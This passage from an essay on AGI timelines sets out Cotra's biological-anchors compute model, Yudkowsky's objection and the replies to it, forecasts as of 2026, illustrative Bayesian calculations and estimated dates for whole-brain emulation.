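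The evolution anchor assumes that engineers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the brain:

10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons × 10²⁰ animals alive at a time × 10⁵ FLOP/s each = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The figure of 10⁵ is so low because it is based on a tiny worm as the average animal. Worms outnumber larger animals by so much that the larger ones hardly affect the total. The estimate leaves out the animals' environment, which a program that re-ran evolution would also have to simulate. An equal amount of computation for the environment would provide about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface. This might be enough for a crude environment, but nobody knows how crude it could be and still produce intelligence.

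The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched among short genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra gave the genome about 7.5 × 10⁸ adjustable values, roughly one for each byte. Each trial is slow because a genome can be evaluated only after it has grown a brain and the animal has lived. Allowing for this delay brings the total to about 10³³.

Cotra's forecast relies mostly on the neural-network anchors. She compared natural and artificial designs, which suggested that nature's are usually more efficient, so she assumed an AI system would need ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At about 10 FLOP/s per weight, such a network would have 10¹⁵ weights. She then used past results on how training computation grows with network size to estimate that training would take at least 10³⁰ FLOP.

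The rest depends on the "horizon", how long a system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. The horizon is about a second for someone playing a slot machine and perhaps ten years for someone starting a company. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, each needing about a thousand times as much training as the one before.

These anchors correspond to different positions on the third premise. The lifetime anchor is about right if engineers already have a learning method and a starting design as good as a child's. The evolution anchor applies if they have neither and can only find them through a search as blind as evolution. None of the anchors requires anyone to copy or understand a brain.

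### From computation to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost about $10 quadrillion. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap between that cost and what developers would spend. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years.

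A simplified version of her calculation, using two and a half years for the algorithms, goes like this:

cost in 2025: $10¹⁶ ÷ 2² (algorithms) ÷ 2² (prices) ≈ $6 × 10¹⁴

gap between cost and spending: 6 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 600,000, or about 19 doublings

rate of closing: 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year

date: 2025 + 19 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2040

The full model is more conservative. It uses wide ranges for its estimates, limits spending to about 1% of GDP and gives some weight to the anchors that require more compute. It estimates a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

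The anchors span 17 factors of ten, which may seem too wide a range to be any use. But in the simplified version each extra factor of ten adds only about two and a half years, because the trends are exponential. If every neuron did as much computing as a seven-layer network, the brain's total would rise about two-million-fold and the date would move back by at least 16 years. (The true delay would be longer, since bigger networks also need more training data.)

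The trends can't continue forever, though, because spending can't outgrow the economy and chips have physical limits. The computation required under the most expensive anchors may therefore never become affordable. *Biological Anchors* also tried less generous economic assumptions and different weights. These changes moved the overall median only from 2052 to about 2065, but the evolution and long-horizon anchors each gave less than a 50% chance of success this century.

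### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, thinks this whole method is a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), most of which is an invented dialogue, he argues that the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power people have
- how much they know about building minds
- how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge

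Forecasters can graph computing power, but nobody has graphed the other two factors. The brain provides one data point, on how much computation evolution needed, and evolution worked very differently from an engineer.

Yudkowsky compares forecasting AGI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use power. He thinks brains and AI systems will turn out to use computation just as differently, and that forecasting from computation seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details yet.

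One character in the dialogue suggests that general intelligence might require simulating the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter, an extreme form of the third premise. Yudkowsky grants that uploading a particular person might need that much detail, but he finds it wildly implausible that every one of those chemical flows contributes to intelligence. He also expects that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do much of its work in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps a second in sequence, and some tasks take far less computation that way.

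Yudkowsky concludes that these forecasts will tend to be too late. Knowledge mostly accumulates, so the best known way to build a mind takes fewer resources over time, often because of ideas that nobody could have put in a model beforehand. He also cites "Platt's law", a joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Yudkowsky admits he made a forecast of this sort himself as a teenager in 1999, when he called 2020 the most realistic date.

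### Replies to Yudkowsky

*Biological Anchors* collects several replies, including one from Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI steadily improved as it used more power and had begun to match insects at about the power an insect uses. He thought something like that was true of computation and knew of no better measure.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that computing power has driven more of AI's progress than ideas have, partly because researchers find new methods once they have enough computing power to try them. If so, the hardware trend is also a rough guide to when researchers will find new methods.

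Paul Christiano compared the importance of hardware and algorithms in chess. With modern algorithms, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, they could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. This makes hardware look much more important. But Christiano noted that algorithms look more important if the goal is to match the programs of 2015, because the old algorithms basically can't reach that level with any amount of computing power.

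That exception matters a lot for AGI, which nobody has built yet. If today's methods are like the chess programs of 1995, more hardware may never be enough without a better method. Yudkowsky expects new methods to bring AGI sooner, but his argument also allows for later dates, since deep learning might fail to produce AGI and its replacement might take decades to find or need even more computation. Forecasters before Cotra who relied on the brain's computing power mostly erred by predicting AGI too early.

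### The forecast six years later

The lifetime anchor has had the clearest test. *Biological Anchors* pointed out that the anchor's 10²⁴ FLOP was only slightly more than it took to train GPT-3, so if the anchor were right, OpenAI should have reached human-level AI by accident while making GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty times the anchor's estimate for a childhood. GPT-4 was a big improvement but not AGI, so the learning methods of 2023 were much less efficient than a child's or lacked something that a child is born with.

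Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve now looks too low. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Changing only the halving time in the simplified calculation, from two and a half years to eight months, moves the date from 2040 to about 2031. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation would move the date less. But the eight-month figure comes from predicting text, and it may not apply to skills such as learning on the job.

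*Biological Anchors* gave the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus as 2052, the same as Cotra's. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. By July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system" was October 2032, though the earlier question may have been worded differently.

So far Yudkowsky has been right about the direction of the error, since most people who changed their forecasts moved to earlier dates. Karnofsky was right to doubt that a new approach would soon replace deep learning, since the systems that now solve research mathematics are still large neural networks. Many leading models now use "mixture of experts", which saves computation by running only part of a network on each input. Yudkowsky's essay mentions it as an example of a method he didn't expect to succeed.

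### How the third premise changes a forecast

Cotra's model leaves out the possibility that AGI requires a near-copy of the brain. A simpler calculation, using only invented numbers, can include it.

Suppose that an optimist and a skeptic agree about how quickly people could build AGI by each route, but disagree about which route is necessary:

| What AGI needs | Chance of AGI by 2040 in that case | Optimist's weight | Skeptic's weight |
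|---|---|---|---|
| Only present methods, scaled up and refined | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| New principles, from the brain or elsewhere | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| A near-copy of a brain | 5% | 5% | 60% |

Each forecast is the sum of weight times chance:

optimist: 0.70 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 76%

skeptic: 0.10 × 90% + 0.30 × 50% + 0.60 × 5% = 27%

They agree completely about how hard it is to copy a brain, and the whole gap of 49 points comes from the third premise.

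Proof that brain emulation is impossible before 2040 would barely change either forecast. The skeptic's would fall from 27% to 24%, and the optimist's would fall by a quarter of a percentage point. Further biological arguments that simulation is hard could therefore lower either forecast by at most three percentage points, unless they also show that AGI requires simulating a brain.

Evidence about what AI can do without a brain model has a much larger effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of AI solving research-level mathematics by 2026 was 80% if present methods suffice for AGI, 40% if AGI needs new principles, and 10% if it needs a near-copy of the brain. Given that success, the skeptic's weights on these three views change under Bayes' rule from 10/30/60 to about 31/46/23. The skeptic's forecast for 2040 then rises from 27% to 52%, and the optimist's rises from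 76% to 83%.

The skeptic can dispute those likelihoods. Someone who always thought mathematics was a narrow skill that machines could master without general intelligence would put all three figures close together, so the result would change their forecast little. That position is reasonable for anyone who held it before the result, but less convincing from people who used to say AI would never manage mathematics.

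Real forecasts are more complicated, because a partial understanding of the brain might be enough to build AGI, and people mean different things by "AGI by 2040." But anyone who gives a date has implicitly chosen how much weight to give each assumption.

### Dates for a human brain emulation

In his Asimov Press essay, Schons, the project lead of the 2025 emulation report, estimates that researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, in the next three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars.

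He calls these figures optimistic and says his uncertainty is high. The costs could easily be ten times greater, and the work could take ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for a human. That would put a human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to about 2100. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. An emulation of a particular person, with their memories, would come later.

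Official plans for mice roughly fit these dates. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to map the wiring of about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build what is needed to map the rest by 2033.

Recording activity is the weakest part of the schedule. Schons estimates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would produce 14 billion readings a second in a mouse brain and 17 trillion in a human brain. The best methods produce on the order of a million. If recording capacity keeps doubling every two and a half years, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it has since 2008, it will reach the mouse figure around 2060 and the human figure in the 2080s. Schons's dates therefore depend on researchers learning to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative.

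His budget is also hard to reconcile with his own estimate, a simple extrapolation from the mouse, that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion.

### Current forecasts for AGI

Few recent AGI forecasts use the brain at all. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, pays close attention to METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16 hours in spring 2026 to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings. At that rate, AI systems would reach 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028.

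This is only an extrapolation, and METR's measure uses mostly software tasks and a 50% success rate. But these are problems with measuring AI, which more neuroscience wouldn't fix.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas AGI at about human level would only have to match an ordinary professional. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

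On that definition, the median date for AGI is close to Schons's date for a human brain emulation, though the two aren't directly comparable because his is an optimistic estimate, not a median. If Metaculus's date of 2032 is right, AGI would arrive at least 15 years before the emulation.

### Koene's case for emulation as a hedge

The order in which brain emulation and other kinds of AGI arrive also depends on whether emulating a brain requires understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, written at the Future of Humanity Institute, has a section headed "Little need for whole-system understanding", and Robin Hanson made a similar argument against Linden. If they are right, researchers could emulate a brain without knowing why it works, so an emulation could in principle come before any other kind of AGI.

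If they are wrong, brain emulation will probably come after another form of AGI. Researchers who understood the brain well enough to find the faults in a copy of it would also know a lot about how it learns. An engineer could then write a much simpler program that learned the same way, without scanning anyone's brain.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and the founder of Carboncopies, has worked on emulation since 1994, according to MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). He treats emulation partly as a way to gain understanding. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AGI soon.

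Aschenbrenner argued that people should measure their uncertainty about AGI in factors of ten of "effective compute", which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, rather than in years. He estimated that effective compute would grow by more than ten factors of ten this decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law alone. Someone who thinks AGI could need anywhere from zero to 20 more factors of ten, with each number equally likely, should therefore put about half their probability on AGI arriving this decade.

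That pace can't last, because training clusters that cost $100 billion to $1 trillion are close to the most anyone could pay for. Aschenbrenner called the situation "this decade or bust". Koene considers the "bust" case, in which the largest affordable clusters don't produce AGI. Further progress would then depend on new ideas, which may well have to come from the brain. He thinks anyone who wants to hedge against this should work on brain emulation now.

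He also explains why neuroscience in general wouldn't be enough. Different parts of the brain use different methods, and he thinks that together they achieve things no single method could, however much computing power it had. Someone who studies only the visual cortex, or only the hippocampus, would miss that. He wants models built from detailed scans of one individual's tissue, so that researchers can follow a single thought through the circuit from beginning to end. He distrusts explanations that rest only on correlations in the data, a concern also raised in the microprocessor study, which he cites.

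Hedging makes sense because brain research takes a long time, and people who wait until AI stalls will have waited too long. The argument is weaker when it moves from needing new ideas to needing ideas from the brain, and then to needing whole-brain emulation in particular. Backpropagation and the transformer owed little to neuroscience, and the next important idea may also owe little to it. A human emulation in the late 2040s would also come too late to help in the 2030s, so any early benefit would have to come from work on flies, fish and mice. Koene runs an organisation that promotes this research, but he says it will be clear within a few years whether his scenario applies. AI's results in 2026 don't look like a stall, though spending hasn't reached Aschenbrenner's ceiling yet.

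### Whether AI could speed up neuroscience

Schons says PATHFINDER, the AI neuron-tracing tool, already cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. He expects AI to speed up some other steps enormously, but doubts that these gains will compound across the whole process. Tissue processing and experiments on live animals take time, and many steps can't start until earlier ones have succeeded.

Suppose a project has 20 years of work left, with 8 years of analysis and 12 of laboratory work that has to happen in sequence. AI that made the analysis a hundred times faster would shorten the project to about 12 years. To shorten it further, AI would also have to speed up the laboratory work.

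More money could help, because laboratories can run many microscopes at once. At the imaging speed of one leading team, 65 microscopes would need five years to map a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume, so it would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years, or 90,000 microscopes running for a decade. Not all testing can happen in parallel, however. To find out whether an emulated mouse learns over six months as a real one does, researchers have to observe a real mouse for six months.

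Even a finished brain emulation would be an expensive way to do intelligent work. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with simple neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour each, the simulation would cost $40,000 an hour, enough to hire 400 people at $100 an hour.

AI could change these figures by designing faster microscopes and running the factories that make them. But a system that could do both would already be close to AGI, so AGI would probably arrive before the brain emulation was finished.
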